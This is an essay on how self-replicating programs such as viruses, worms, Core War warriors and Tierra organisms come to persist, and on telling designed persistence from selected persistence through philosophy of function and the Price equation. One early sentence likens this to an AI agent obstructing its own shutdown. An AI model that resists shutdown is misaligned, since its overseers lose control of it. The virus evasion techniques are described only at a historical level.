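# Designed and selected persistence in self-replicating code

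## Self-replicating programs and the conditions for evolution

Self-replicating code is any program that copies itself when it runs. Examples include computer viruses and worms, many of the programs that hobbyists write for Core War (a game in which programs are written to stop one another inside a simulated computer), and the "digital organisms" that biologists breed in software to study evolution. Many of these programs are hard to get rid of. Persistence means only that a program, or its line of copies, continues to exist, and does not imply a goal or a wish to survive.

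A program's ability to survive deletion can be designed or selected. Suppose a computer's owner deletes program A and finds it restored the next morning. Its persistence is designed if its author wrote a routine that keeps a spare copy in another folder and restores the original whenever it goes missing. Program B, on a second computer, does the same, but nobody wrote the routine. B descends from a program that copied itself with occasional errors, one of which happened to leave a working spare behind. Owners deleted the relatives that had no spare, and B's ancestors remained, so B's persistence is selected. The two programs look alike to their owners, which raises the questions of how anyone could tell them apart and what an observer may infer from the answer. The same questions arise when an AI agent obstructs its own shutdown.

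### Viruses, worms and ordinary programs

Cohen (1987) defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, described how viruses worked on the personal computers of the time. The virus is a short stretch of machine code, typically 200 to 4,000 bytes, inside a larger host program. Most viruses attach their code to the host's and alter its start-up information so that the viral code runs first when a user launches the program. In the simplest case, that code picks another program on the disk, writes a copy of itself into it, and passes control to the host, which then works as before. The user may notice nothing except that a file has grown. The cycle repeats when somebody runs the newly infected program, and anyone who receives a copy of that program also receives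 the virus. Many viruses also carry a payload, a component that isn't needed for replication but does something else, such as printing a message or erasing files.

A virus can spread through a file only if the machine executes instructions in it. The file can be a document, if it contains commands that an application carries out.

A worm is a complete program that runs without a host program and travels from machine to machine over a network, leaving other programs unmodified. Spafford credits the first description of worms to John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, who reported in 1982 on programs that moved between workstations doing chores such as reclaiming file space and delivering mail. The Internet Worm of November 1988 replicated on thousands of machines, clogging them and their networks, and performed no such chores. Both count as worms because the definition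 depends on whether a program has to modify another program to spread, not on whether it causes harm.

A self-replicating program, such as a virus, contains the instructions for copying itself, and these are copied along with the rest of it. Ordinary software also exists in enormous numbers of copies, but other programs do the copying. A user who wants a second copy of a text editor gives the operating system a command, and the editor's own code plays no part.

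Spafford points out that Cohen's formal definition of a virus includes every program capable of self-reproduction, so compilers, editors and standard file-transfer programs would all count as viruses. He separates ordinary software from viruses on the practical grounds that users know its general nature, have at least implicitly agreed to what it does, and closely control its copying. Liveware, developed by the computer scientist Harold Thimbleby and his colleagues, falls in between. It spreads by itself to carry information or updates, but announces its presence and asks the user's permission before it acts. It is still self-replicating code because its own instructions do the copying, even though the user's consent changes who controls the spread.

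Strictly speaking, the computer copies a self-replicating program by following the program's instructions. Spafford compares a virus to the blueprints of a photocopier. Somebody else has to build the photocopier before it can copy the blueprints. "Self-replicating" is shorthand for a program that contains the instructions for its own copying and is on a machine that will follow them.

### Core War

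Viruses are poor subjects for study because they spread on other people's machines and nobody can recall them. In Core War, programs also copy themselves through memory, but only inside a simulated computer whose rules are short enough to state nearly in full. According to *Core War Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, D. G. Jones and A. K. Dewdney of the University of Western Ontario published the first guidelines in March 1984, and Dewdney's column in *Scientific American* made the game popular. Three programmers at Bell Labs played a forerunner, Darwin, in the early 1960s, according to the web page *CORE WARS/COREWARS*. Players call the competing programs warriors and write them in a small language named Redcode. The rules below come from *Annotated Draft of the Proposed 1994 Core War Standard* (Strack and Durham, 1994), with the settings most common in tournaments.

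The battlefield, called the core, is a ring of memory cells that each hold one instruction. There are usually 8,000 cells, numbered 0 to 7,999. The simulator does all arithmetic modulo the size of the core, so the cell after 7,999 is cell 0. Before a battle, the simulator fills every cell with a DAT (data) instruction, which does nothing useful when run. It then loads two warriors of at most 100 instructions each, at a random distance from each other.

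A Redcode instruction consists of a command and two address fields. Addresses are relative to the instruction that contains them, so 0 means the same cell, 1 means the next cell, and -5 means five cells back. A warrior therefore cannot determine its position in the ring. MOV A, B copies the contents of cell A into cell B, so MOV 102, -5 copies the contents of the cell 102 places ahead into the cell five places behind. JMP sends execution to another cell. SPL splits execution in two, giving the same warrior two processes, each carrying out instructions at its own place in the core.

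The simulator, known as MARS (Memory Array Redcode Simulator), alternates between the two warriors, executing one instruction from each in turn. After each instruction, the warrior's execution moves to the next memory cell unless the instruction causes a jump. A warrior gets no extra turns for having more processes. If it has three, each runs on every third of the warrior's turns, so adding processes slows them all.

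A process dies when it executes a DAT or divides by zero. MARS then removes it from the warrior's list of processes, and a warrior whose list is empty has lost. Warriors therefore usually attack by writing a DAT into a cell that the opponent is going to run. Dewdney's Dwarf, one of the earliest warriors, consists of four instructions and writes a DAT to every fourth cell around the ring. *The beginners' guide to Redcode* explains that Dwarf doesn't hit itself because the ring's size, 8,000 cells, is divisible by four, so the bombing comes back to exactly the cell where Dwarf keeps its own DAT. A cycle is one instruction from each side, and if both warriors still have a running process after 80,000 cycles, the battle is a tie.

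Under these rules, MARS counts processes regardless of the code they run. A warrior can therefore lose every instruction its author wrote and still be in the game, as long as one of its processes keeps landing on an executable instruction.

A win earns 3 points, a tie 1 and a loss 0. The manual page *pmars*, which documents the standard simulator, gives the general rule behind these numbers. Each surviving warrior receives

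(W × W − 1) / S

points, where W is the number of warriors that entered, S is the number still running at the end, and the division drops any remainder. With two warriors the numerator is 3. A sole survivor gets 3/1 = 3, and two survivors get 3/2, which rounds down to 1 each. In the long-running e-mail tournament called King of the Hill, a new warrior fights 100 battles against each of the 20 programs on the current list. Suppose that against one opponent it survives all 100 battles and never kills. It collects 100 points. A warrior that wins 34 and dies in the other 66 collects 102. That is the intention, according to Andersen (2001), in *The Garden*, who says that the scoring encourages strategies that win over strategies that simply survive. So a Core War score measures something close to persistence, but the two can come apart.

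### The imp

The simplest warrior is a single instruction, MOV 0, 1, which players call the imp. Dewdney describes how it works in *A program called MICE nibbles its way to victory*. Address 0 is the cell that holds the instruction and address 1 is the next cell, so the imp copies itself one cell forward. Execution then moves to that next cell, as it always does after a MOV, and the copy runs. If the imp starts in cell 100 of an otherwise empty core, its first three turns place copies in cells 101, 102 and 103.

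| | Cell 100 | Cell 101 | Cell 102 | Cell 103 | Runs next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | MOV 0, 1 | DAT | DAT | DAT | cell 100 |
| After turn 1 | MOV 0, 1 | MOV 0, 1 | DAT | DAT | cell 101 |
| After turn 2 | MOV 0, 1 | MOV 0, 1 | MOV 0, 1 | DAT | cell 102 |
| After turn 3 | MOV 0, 1 | MOV 0, 1 | MOV 0, 1 | MOV 0, 1 | cell 103 |

The cell in front of the imp holds a DAT, which would end the process if executed, but the imp overwrites it with a copy of itself one turn before execution gets there. After 7,999 turns the ring is full of copies, only one of which runs at any moment. A battle of 80,000 cycles allows ten circuits.

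When an imp runs into another warrior, it writes MOV 0, 1 over that warrior's code, cell by cell. The victim's process eventually reaches the overwritten code, executes MOV 0, 1, and becomes a second imp, following the first around the core. Even if none of the victim's original instructions remain, its process is still running, so MARS counts it as alive and the battle ends in a tie. This is why *The beginners' guide to Redcode* warns newcomers that the imp won't win many games.

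### What natural selection requires

The imp copies itself about as efficiently as a program can, but it doesn't evolve. Evolution by natural selection requires variation, heredity and differences in fitness. Variation means that members of a population differ from one another. Heredity means that a copy resembles the particular program it came from, including in that program's unusual features. Differences in fitness mean that some versions leave more copies than others because of how they differ.

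Suppose a population starts with one copy each of a slow and a fast version of a program. In every round, each slow copy leaves two copies, each fast copy leaves three, and the parents disappear. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ slow copies and 3ⁿ fast ones. After ten rounds there are 1,024 slow copies and 59,049 fast ones, and the fast version has grown from half of the population to 98.3 percent.

If a coin toss decides whether each new copy is slow or fast, regardless of its parent, there is no heredity. The population still varies and the fast copies still leave more offspring, but about half of every generation is fast. If copies do inherit their parent's version but both versions leave two copies each, the shares stay at one half. In a small population with random deaths, the shares would change at random and one version might even take over, but by luck and not because of its code.

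Selection requires variation, and an imp alone in the core produces none. Once it has filled the core, all 8,000 cells contain MOV 0, 1. Heredity is perfect and the copying never stops, but no later turn changes the core's contents. If someone alters a cell ahead of the running process to MOV 0, 2, the core briefly contains a variant. But when the imp reaches the cell just before the variant, it overwrites the variant with MOV 0, 1, so the variant never executes and leaves no descendants.

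Anyone who wants warriors to evolve has to add the missing conditions. Andersen's program, for instance, starts with a population of differing warriors, scores them in battle, and makes more copies of the high scorers, introducing random changes as it copies them.

Researchers in artificial life study living systems by trying to build something like them. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, they became interested in self-replicating programs because these already seemed to have several of the properties they used to define life, such as reproduction, a stored description of oneself and interaction with an environment. The programs could serve both as test cases for those definitions and as working models of evolution. Spafford judged that no virus of his day evolved, but the biologist Thomas Ray built a system called Tierra in which self-copying programs did.

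## How to tell a designed trait from a selected one

The viruses of Spafford's day and Ray's self-copying programs both persisted, so we can tell little from persistence alone about what caused it, what a program's features are for, or whether the program has any drive to keep going. People often treat these questions as one.

### Three claims about persistence

Someone who calls a program hard to kill may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The weakest is that the program persists. A stronger claim is that it has a feature whose function is to make it persist, such as a routine that restores deleted files. The strongest is that it has a self-preservation drive, which is an agent's disposition to keep itself running across many situations and tasks.

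A program can persist without any feature for doing so. An old text editor may sit on an archive disk for thirty years because nobody has wiped the disk. A Core War warrior that an imp has overrun also persists, but nothing in its own code is there to make it persist.

A program can also have a feature for persisting without having a drive to persist. Program A restores the original from a spare copy, which takes little more than one check and one copying command. It does nothing to stop an owner who deletes both files or unplugs the disk. A drive would have to operate in a wider range of circumstances. In *Teleological functional explanations*, the philosopher Mihnea Capraru calls the relevant property plasticity. A system is plastic if it tends to reach a certain state from many starting points, and despite disturbances, because it adjusts to them. A homing pigeon released in a strange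 place, or blown off course, corrects its flight. A candle flame bent by the wind also returns to its upright shape, but the surrounding air pushes it back, without any adjustment by the flame. Program A has a little plasticity, since it responds to deletion and nothing else. Capraru doesn't think that plasticity amounts to having a purpose, so even a very plastic program would not necessarily have one.

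The inferences also fail in the other direction. An agent with a strong drive to keep running may lose power a second after it starts. If program A's author mistyped the name of the spare's folder, the routine restores nothing, but its function is still to restore the program. Any theory of function has to allow for things that fail to perform their function.

### Function as history

An influential theory of function began with the philosopher Larry Wright in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026), Wright held that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Noses hold up glasses, but that isn't why people have noses, so holding up glasses is not the nose's function.

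Ruth Millikan, in a 1984 book, and Karen Neander, in papers from 1991, took the "because" in "because X does Z" to refer to history. On their reading, a heart is there because earlier hearts pumped blood and their owners left descendants. Philosophers usually group Wright with them as "etiological" theorists, after the Greek word for cause. Millikan objects to this, pointing out that Wright denied that "because X does Z" can be reduced to a statement about what things like X did in the past. The idea that past selection determines functions is therefore hers and Neander's more than Wright's.

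Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a rough version of her definition. To have F as its "proper function", an item must meet one of two conditions:

1. The item is a copy of earlier items that actually did F, partly because of the properties it has inherited from them, and it exists because they did F.
2. Some earlier device produced the item, that device had F as its own proper function, and it normally gets F done by producing items of this kind.

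Program B, whose spare copy nobody wrote, meets the first condition. It exists because its ancestors' spare copies restored them after deletion. Program A meets the second condition. Millikan argues that a person's conscious intentions themselves have proper functions, which match what the person intends. If the programmer writes a routine intending it to help the program survive deletion, the routine gets a "derived" function from that intention.

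A selected routine has the function of restoring the program only if some earlier copy of the routine restored one, whereas a designed routine can have that function without any earlier success. Millikan's example is a can opener built on an entirely new principle, which is still a can opener even if it never opens a can. If an investigator has every version of a program and the restoring routine works in none of them, selection for restoring cannot explain the routine. If the routine fails now but worked in an ancestor, design and selection both remain possible.

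Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defines a trait's proper function more simply, as the effect for which natural selection selected it. In a longer wording of hers, which the philosopher David Buller quotes, earlier items of the same type must have produced the effect, the effect must have contributed to their bearers' fitness, and that contribution must have caused selection of the underlying genotype. In program B's case, the code for making spares must have spread because spares brought programs back. It isn't enough that the spare would be useful or that B's ancestors happened to have one.

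Artefacts fit this definition less easily. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* says that any such theory has to explain how what a thing does is linked to the fact that it exists. For an artefact, the link is the maker's intention, and where there was no maker, natural selection is the obvious candidate. Neander covers both cases by calling intentional design a different sort of selection, carried out by an agent with forethought. Capraru replies that designers often build the first thing they think of, without trying or even imagining an alternative, so no part of the process counts as selection.

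Other philosophers have considered only artefacts. In Capraru's survey, Beth Preston derives their functions from a cultural counterpart of natural selection, in which people keep reproducing the tools that have served them. This account leaves out newly invented tools, which have no such history. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas derive the functions of artefacts from human intention, which covers new tools but leaves out functions that nobody planned. *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective* argues that the biological notion of fitness has no cultural counterpart.

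Fitness is much easier to apply to self-replicating code than to other artefacts. Unlike a chair, a computer virus leaves copies that someone could in principle count, so fitness means nearly the same for it as for a bacterium. Because a self-replicating program is an artefact that can also have descendants, its features can get functions from an author, from selection, or from both. Capraru objects that nothing unites Millikan's two conditions. That is a fair objection to a general theory of purpose, but it does not matter here, because the aim is to tell a history of design from a history of selection.

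Function can also be defined without reference to history. Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of the larger system. In this sense, the function of clouds in the water cycle is to make rain, although, as Millikan remarks, clouds have no purpose. The restoring routines in programs A and B have the same function in Cummins's sense, and a reader can establish this from the code without knowing where either program came from. Many philosophers accept both this notion and the historical one, and use them for different questions.

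### The accidental double

Critics of the historical account raise the problem of exact duplicates. Millikan discusses scattered molecules that come together by chance and form a perfect double of a living person. By her definition, the double's heart does not have the function of pumping blood, because it is not a copy of any earlier heart. Similarly, suppose a faulty disk writes random bytes into an empty file and the result happens to match program B exactly. The new file will make spares and survive deletion just as B does, but by Millikan's definition its spare-making routine has no function. Many people find this absurd, and theories based only on a thing's present properties avoid it.

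Millikan accepts the implication. She compares the double to fool's gold, which people can mistake for gold even though they know what the word means. In her view, a thing's present structure is a sign of its function, as red litmus paper is a sign of acid. The sign is extremely reliable, because nothing nearly as complicated as a living body has ever come about without the right kind of history. But having the right structure isn't what gives a thing its purpose, just as turning litmus paper red isn't what makes something an acid. She adds that no part of the accidental double could be defective, because there is no standard for it to fall short of.

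This reply works well for hearts but less well for code, because code that does something interesting can be very short. A generator of random 16-bit strings produces any particular string once in 65,536 tries on average, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The imp is a single instruction, so imps may well arise by chance. A 200-byte routine, the size of a small virus, is one of 2^1,600 possible strings, a number with 482 digits. Many different strings would do the same job, which improves the odds, but luck is still an implausible explanation for such a routine.

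Even if a complicated structure is a reliable sign that something has a function, it doesn't indicate whether the function came from design or selection. Dewdney typed MOV 0, 1 on purpose, but random changes to another warrior could produce the same instruction, which might then spread because it kept the warrior alive. The two instructions would be identical, so examining them couldn't reveal which was designed. Longer routines may contain surviving traces of their history, such as a tidy layout or a joke in the comments, but interpreting these depends on knowing what programmers and copying errors usually leave behind.

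### Where the variants came from and what kept them

Whether a trait is designed or selected depends on its past, mainly on where the variants came from and what determined which of them remained. The table applies these two questions to four cases.

| Case | Where the variants came from | What decided which remained | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed persistence | A programmer wrote the feature | The programmer's judgement that it would keep the program going | Program A's restoring routine |
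| Selection among variants that humans wrote | Programmers wrote several versions | Differences in how well the released versions survived or spread | Ten hand-written viruses, nine of which users manage to remove |
| Selection on a set score | Random changes during copying | A measure that an experimenter chose | Andersen's warriors, which his program scored in battle |
| Selection by copying | Random changes during copying | How many copies each program made of itself, with no outside measure | Programs in Ray's Tierra |

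We need to ask these questions separately because their answers can vary independently. In the King of the Hill tournament, people write the warriors and a set score determines which stay on the list, so the tournament falls between two rows of the table. AI training fits the table only loosely because a set score usually adjusts one model instead of choosing among many copies.

The two questions also bear on an old dispute, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, over whether natural selection is itself a source of variation, as Neander argued, or only a filter on variants that arise independently, as Elliott Sober argued. A small calculation illustrates Neander's view. Suppose a useful routine needs two changes, X and Y, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring whenever a program is copied. In a population that makes 1,000 copies per generation, both changes occur in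 the same copy about once in 1,000 generations. But if X is useful by itself and spreads to the whole population, Y will occur alongside it about once per generation. Selection causes neither change but makes the combination far more likely to appear. The origin of a variant may thus depend on earlier rounds of selection, so an investigator has to ask both questions about every step in a trait's history.

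When the steps have different answers, the trait is partly designed and partly selected. An experimenter may write the first self-copying program by hand and leave its later improvement to copying errors. Some macro viruses, which use an office program's scripting language and travel inside documents, changed through faulty copying after their release. In the example of the ten viruses, a programmer designed the feature that saved the surviving one. That feature is now common, and the other nine viruses are rare, through selection, because users failed to remove the virus that had it.

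The difference between selection by a set score and selection by copying is also a matter of degree, which depends on how closely the rules specify what will succeed. An experimenter who applies no score still decides how much memory there is and which programs the system deletes when memory runs out. If the system always deletes the largest program first, small programs will take over almost as surely as if the experimenter had scored programs by size.

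The line between luck and selection is similarly blurred. One of B's ancestors might have survived a single deletion because it had a spare. Millikan asks how many drivers must escape accidents because they love speed before saving lives becomes the function of loving speed. She answers that no number of lucky escapes is enough unless selection has favoured the trait for that effect. Capraru prefers to say that the trait gains the function by degrees, as such events come to explain more of its presence. On either view, one rescue is not enough, and the evidence has to show that spares regularly helped B's ancestors survive.

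A trait's origin may also differ from what maintains it now. Capraru retells an example from Philip Kitcher in which selection long ago gave a population of moths a camouflaging wing pattern. Recently, a few moths with even better patterns appeared, but insecticide killed them before their camouflage could matter. Kitcher's intuition is that the old pattern still has the function of camouflage, even though only an accident has preserved it lately. Peter Godfrey-Smith, who ties functions to recent selection, accepts that his view may make many ordinary statements about function false. Claims about selection in programs should therefore include a date, because selection may have favoured a routine in the first thousand generations without maintaining it today.

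### The Price equation

George Price, working in London around 1970, found an equation that separates two ways in which a trait can become more common. It compares an old population with the new one that descends from it:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

The symbols have the following meanings.

- z is a program's trait value. For a trait that a program either has or lacks, z is 1 for carriers and 0 for the rest.
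- z̄ is the average of z over the population, which for such a trait is the share of carriers. Δz̄ is the change in that average from the old population to the new one.
- w is the number of copies that a program contributes to the new population. If the program itself survives, it counts as one of them. w̄ is the average of w.
- Δz is the average trait value among a program's copies minus the program's own trait value. It is 0 if all the copies are faithful.
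- E stands for the average over all programs in the old population.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which equals E(w × z) − w̄ × z̄. It is positive when programs with high trait values leave more copies than average.

The equation follows from the definitions. A program with trait value z has w copies, whose average value is z + Δz. The average over the new population is therefore E(w × (z + Δz)) / w̄, which splits into E(w × z) / w̄ plus E(w × Δz) / w̄. Subtracting the old average, z̄, from the first term leaves (E(w × z) − w̄ × z̄) / w̄, which is the covariance of w and z divided by w̄.

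The covariance term measures how much the trait spread because its carriers left more copies. The other term, often called the transmission term, measures how much copies differ from their parents, whether because of copying errors or because somebody edited them.

Suppose 20 of 100 copies of a program carry a trait such as the spare-making routine. If each carrier leaves 4 copies and each of the others leaves 1, the new population has 80 carriers among 160 copies, so the carriers' share rises from 20 to 50 percent. Let w be the number of copies each program leaves, and let z be 1 for carriers and 0 for the others. The average of w, written w̄, is 1.6, and E(w × z) is 20 × 4 / 100 = 0.8, so the covariance of w and z is 0.8 − 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. Dividing by w̄ gives 0.30, which is the entire rise. The transmission term is zero because every copy has the same z as its parent.

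If every program instead leaves one copy and a programmer adds the trait to 30 copies that lacked it, the share again rises from 20 to 50 percent. But w is the same for all programs, so the covariance is zero, and the transmission term is 30 × 1 / 100 = 0.30. The table also includes a mixed case, in which carriers leave 2 copies, the others leave 1, and a programmer adds the trait to 20 of the new copies.

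| | Carriers copy more | Programmer adds the trait | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers at the start | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Average copies left (w̄) | 1.6 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Covariance term | 0.30 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Transmission term | 0 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Carriers at the end | 80 of 160 | 50 of 100 | 60 of 120 |

An observer who sees only the shares, 20 percent before and 50 percent after, cannot tell these histories apart. Knowing the totals does not always help. Suppose every program leaves one copy and a programmer then releases 60 new carriers. There are now 80 carriers among 160 programs, the same totals as in the case where carriers copied more. The equation does not cover programs without parents in the old population. An analyst who mistook the 60 newcomers for offspring of the original 20 carriers would count 4 copies for each of those carriers, obtain a covariance of 0.48,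 and attribute the whole rise to selection.

Even with correct ancestry, a positive covariance doesn't prove that the trait caused the extra copying. The carriers might all have started on busier networks. A rise in frequency alone, then, cannot reveal whether a trait spread by design, by selection or by luck. Four kinds of record could help:

- Ancestry, meaning a record of which program each copy came from. A simulator can log this as it runs. For viruses in circulation, investigators have to reconstruct it from dated samples and similarities in the code, and a missing sample can make a new release look like a descendant.
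- The source of each change. An author's earlier drafts would show that a person wrote a routine, and a simulator's log would show that a random change produced it. Without either, the size of the step is a clue. A copying error can easily alter one number, whereas forty new instructions that work together on their first appearance suggest a programmer or a piece borrowed from another program.
- A comparison of rates of spread between carriers and otherwise identical programs under the same conditions. Repetition matters because luck alone can carry a trait to every member of a population. In a population of fixed size, a trait that makes no difference and starts at 20 percent will eventually take over in about 20 percent of runs. Taking over in ten runs out of ten would happen by luck about once in ten million attempts. The comparison should also cover different starting shares, since a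 virus that evades detection while rare may lose that advantage once it is common enough for antivirus companies to study.
- Removal of the selection pressure. If program B's relatives kept their spares because owners deleted programs without them, an experimenter can stop the deletions and watch. The trait should stop gaining ground, and over many generations copying errors should damage it, sooner if making spares slows the program down. A routine that a programmer wrote would decay in the same way if the program carrying it copied itself with errors, so this test identifies what maintains a trait now and leaves its origin to the other records.

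## Persistence that programmers wrote: viruses and hand-made Core War programs

People wrote nearly all of the early viruses and warriors by hand, so an investigator can read the code and ask what each part is for. Occasionally, someone who was there has explained it. *A Core War bestiary of viruses, worms and other threats* (Dewdney, 1985) includes several readers' accounts of early self-copying programs. Richard Skrenta, a high-school student in Pittsburgh, had written a virus that spread to his friends' disks and his maths teacher's. He then wrote a program to destroy it, but that program never worked as well as the virus, and the virus he had designed to persist lasted longer than he wanted.

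David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Dewdney about Animal, a guessing game popular with employees at one company. The game improved by asking players for new questions, and a programmer wanted everyone to have the same version, so he made the game copy itself into another user's directory whenever somebody played, overwriting any older copy there. Eventually every directory contained Animal, and the copies were clogging the disks. To get rid of it, somebody released a version that copied itself twice per game and deleted itself after a set date. The original copying routine was meant to distribute updates, but anyone who found it without this explanation could easily have taken it for a way of surviving deletion.

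Most virus authors never explained themselves, so investigators have to infer the purpose of a feature from what it does.

### What virus authors were trying to solve

Spafford sorts the viruses of the MS-DOS era into five "generations" by sophistication, not strictly by date. The simplest viruses do little except copy themselves, and they do nothing to conceal themselves.

A virus that runs only when its host program starts has few opportunities to spread, so programmers wrote the most successful PC viruses to stay in memory after the host had finished. Such a virus changes the operating system's table of service routines so that other programs run the viral code whenever they request a service. After a user has run one infected program, the virus can spread to any program on the machine until the next restart.

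Some older viruses infected the same file repeatedly, so the file kept growing, memory ran short and the owner noticed. Later virus writers made their viruses mark each infected file and skip any file that already had the mark. Defenders could then search for the mark, or add it to clean files so that the virus would skip them.

Antivirus scanners search a disk for byte patterns taken from known viruses. Some virus writers responded with what Spafford calls stealth. A stealth virus in memory intercepts requests that would expose it and returns false information, so the scanner finds nothing wrong.

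Virus writers used armouring to slow down the experts who take a new virus apart to learn how to recognise it. They added confusing and unnecessary code, and sometimes code that attacked antivirus software directly. The extra code made the viruses larger and so easier to notice, and Spafford thought that no virus yet released was complex enough to delay a trained analyst significantly.

In polymorphic viruses, the most recent kind when Spafford wrote, each new copy has a different but equivalent sequence of instructions or is encrypted with a different key, so a scanner cannot rely on one fixed pattern. Some virus writers used bulletin boards to circulate toolkits that let other people add this ability to their own viruses.

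Selection also produces features that solve problems, so the fact that all of these features do so doesn't prove that someone designed them. The early appearance of some of them is stronger evidence. Brain, generally regarded as the first significant MS-DOS virus, dates from January 1986, and Spafford lists it among the early viruses that already had stealth and armoured characteristics. There was no long line of earlier MS-DOS viruses in which copying errors could have gradually built up such routines. The toolkits are even clearer evidence, because somebody packaged the feature for other programmers to use.

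### Why Spafford and Ray denied that viruses evolve

Spafford asked whether computer viruses are a form of life, and his list of life's properties included the ability to evolve. Some IBM PC viruses had more than a dozen variants, with differences ranging from two or three instructions to major changes in how they replicated. But programmers appeared to have created the variants by altering existing viruses to get past antivirus software or cause different damage.

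Polymorphic viruses are a harder case because they change without a programmer's help. Spafford answers that their structure changes but their function does not, and that a person devised the pattern of alteration. He also attributes behaviour that looks lifelike to programmers. The DenZuk virus seeks out and overwrites copies of Brain, and other viruses mark their territory or camouflage themselves. Each such behaviour, he writes, was "wrought by an outside agency: the programmer". Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) similarly wrote in *Darwin Inside the Machines* that, as far as they knew, all new viruses were products of human engineering, and that those that varied their own code kept the same function.

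Another reason to doubt that polymorphism leads to evolution is that natural selection requires variation to be inherited. A scanner may miss one copy of a polymorphic virus because that copy looks unusual. But if the virus picks a random key each time it copies itself, the survivor's offspring will look no more like their parent than like any other copy. They inherit the routine that varies the appearance but not the appearance that escaped detection, so the scanner's failures have no cumulative effect.

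Spafford's argument is weakest for small variants. A difference of two or three instructions could be a copying error, and he doesn't document who made any particular change. His claim that programmers are the only source of change to viruses turned out to be too strong, because faulty copying later produced macro viruses that nobody had written. His argument is much stronger for large features such as stealth, which there is no reason to attribute to a few copying errors.

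In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Thomas Ray (1991) wrote that Core War programs, viruses and worms are capable of replication "but fortunately, not evolution". He thought they were unlikely ever to evolve because ordinary machine code is brittle. Virtually none of the possible strings of instructions work as programs, and a random change to a working program almost certainly breaks it.

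Ray makes the same complaint about Redcode. Some versions of the language appear to have only ten instructions, but each instruction can include two addresses, each with several modes and thousands of possible values. Ray counted every combination as a separate instruction and got a total of about 10^11, compared with 64 "words" in the genetic code. A random change can therefore go wrong in an enormous number of ways.

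Spafford was describing what had happened so far, while Ray was making a prediction from the properties of the code, and Ray wasn't certain of it. His most urgent reason for running his own organisms on a simulated computer was the danger that evolving machine code might turn into viruses or worms, though he added that brittleness might make the danger moot. Experimenters have since evolved warriors in Redcode, so brittleness isn't an absolute barrier.

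### Hand-written warriors

The rules of Core War reward survival, so the features that keep a warrior running reflect what players wanted and expected to work. We can't tell from them whether programs tend to acquire such features when nobody is trying to produce them.

*Core War, a Short History* (2009) calls self-repair the game's holy grail. Several of Dewdney's readers suggested that a warrior keep three copies of itself, with the running copy checking the other two to find and replace damaged instructions. Two copies that disagree don't show which one is damaged, so a third is needed for a majority vote.

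Dewdney had proposed an instruction, PCT, that would protect a chosen cell against the next attempt to overwrite it. He worked out that a warrior of *n* instructions would need nearly 4*n* turns to shield itself completely from a single hit. Before anyone had used PCT in a tournament, two readers, Stephen Peters in New Zealand and Mark Durham in North Carolina, independently thought of using it for attack. Their warrior would drop bombs and protect them, so that an opponent copying itself into the area would fail to overwrite the bombs and would later run into one. Dewdney had not foreseen this use, and he left PCT out to keep the game simple.

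A warrior can also survive by copying itself to new locations. Chip Wendell's eight-instruction warrior, MICE, won the first international tournament against 30 other entries. According to Dewdney, it copied itself to a location some 833 cells further on, started the copy running and then repeated the process, with no limit on the number of copies. Players call such warriors replicators or "paper". A player's tutorial, *Replicator Warriors*, explains that spreading through the core gives a replicator "a long endurance" but leaves it vulnerable to opponents that first stun it by filling it with instructions that multiply its processes and slow them all down.

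Wendell also gave each copy of MICE a way to stop. The copy's first cell held a zero, which the copy kept checking. If the zero had changed, probably because an imp had arrived, the copy let execution run into a cell that couldn't be executed and died. Dewdney describes this as avoiding capture. The copy's death also gave the remaining copies a larger share of the warrior's turns. Wendell designed MICE to persist, but he included a routine for ending individual copies. Anyone looking for a self-preservation drive in MICE would therefore have to say whether they meant a drive in the copy or in the whole line of copies.

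Decoys protect a warrior from opponents that search the core before attacking. The web page *Strategy* describes warriors that move their working parts elsewhere at the start of a battle and leave the original code behind as a distraction. Others quickly fill cells with altered values so that a searching opponent wastes its turns on them. The page also describes the handshake, in which a warrior detects that it is fighting a copy of itself and one of the two copies then kills itself. Since a win is worth three times as much as a tie, the player gives up the survival of one copy for a better score. This is good evidence that players valued survival only as a way to earn points.

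The designers of Darwin, the forerunner of Core War, changed the rules to prevent a program from surviving too well. Bell Laboratories' *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs* (1971) reproduces a letter in which the inventors recall the games of August 1961. Each program could have up to 20 protected cells, and if an opponent touched one, control passed to the program it had attacked. Douglas McIlroy wrote a 15-cell program, which could have protected all its cells. The players lowered the limit "lest it be immortal".

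Robert Morris's program for the same game, which won so thoroughly that the players gave up playing, is harder to classify. It occupied 44 cells and attacked each neighbour at a point a small number of cells into its code. If the attack succeeded, it used the same number on the next victim. If it hit a protected cell, it changed the number the next time it had control. New copies started with a number that had already worked. Morris wrote the whole mechanism, but the program found the number that defeated a particular opponent by trial and error during play. It therefore had a small amount of heritable variation, confined to that number, in an otherwise fixed design.

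### Selection among programs that people wrote

After every round of Darwin, each player could read all the programs and alter their own for the next game. Virus writers also work from one another's code. This suggests an objection to Spafford that doesn't depend on random copying errors. Programmers copy and alter earlier programs, defences or opponents eliminate some of the results, and programmers copy the survivors. So the line of programs has variation, heredity and differences in survival. People supply the variation, but natural selection can act on variation from any source.

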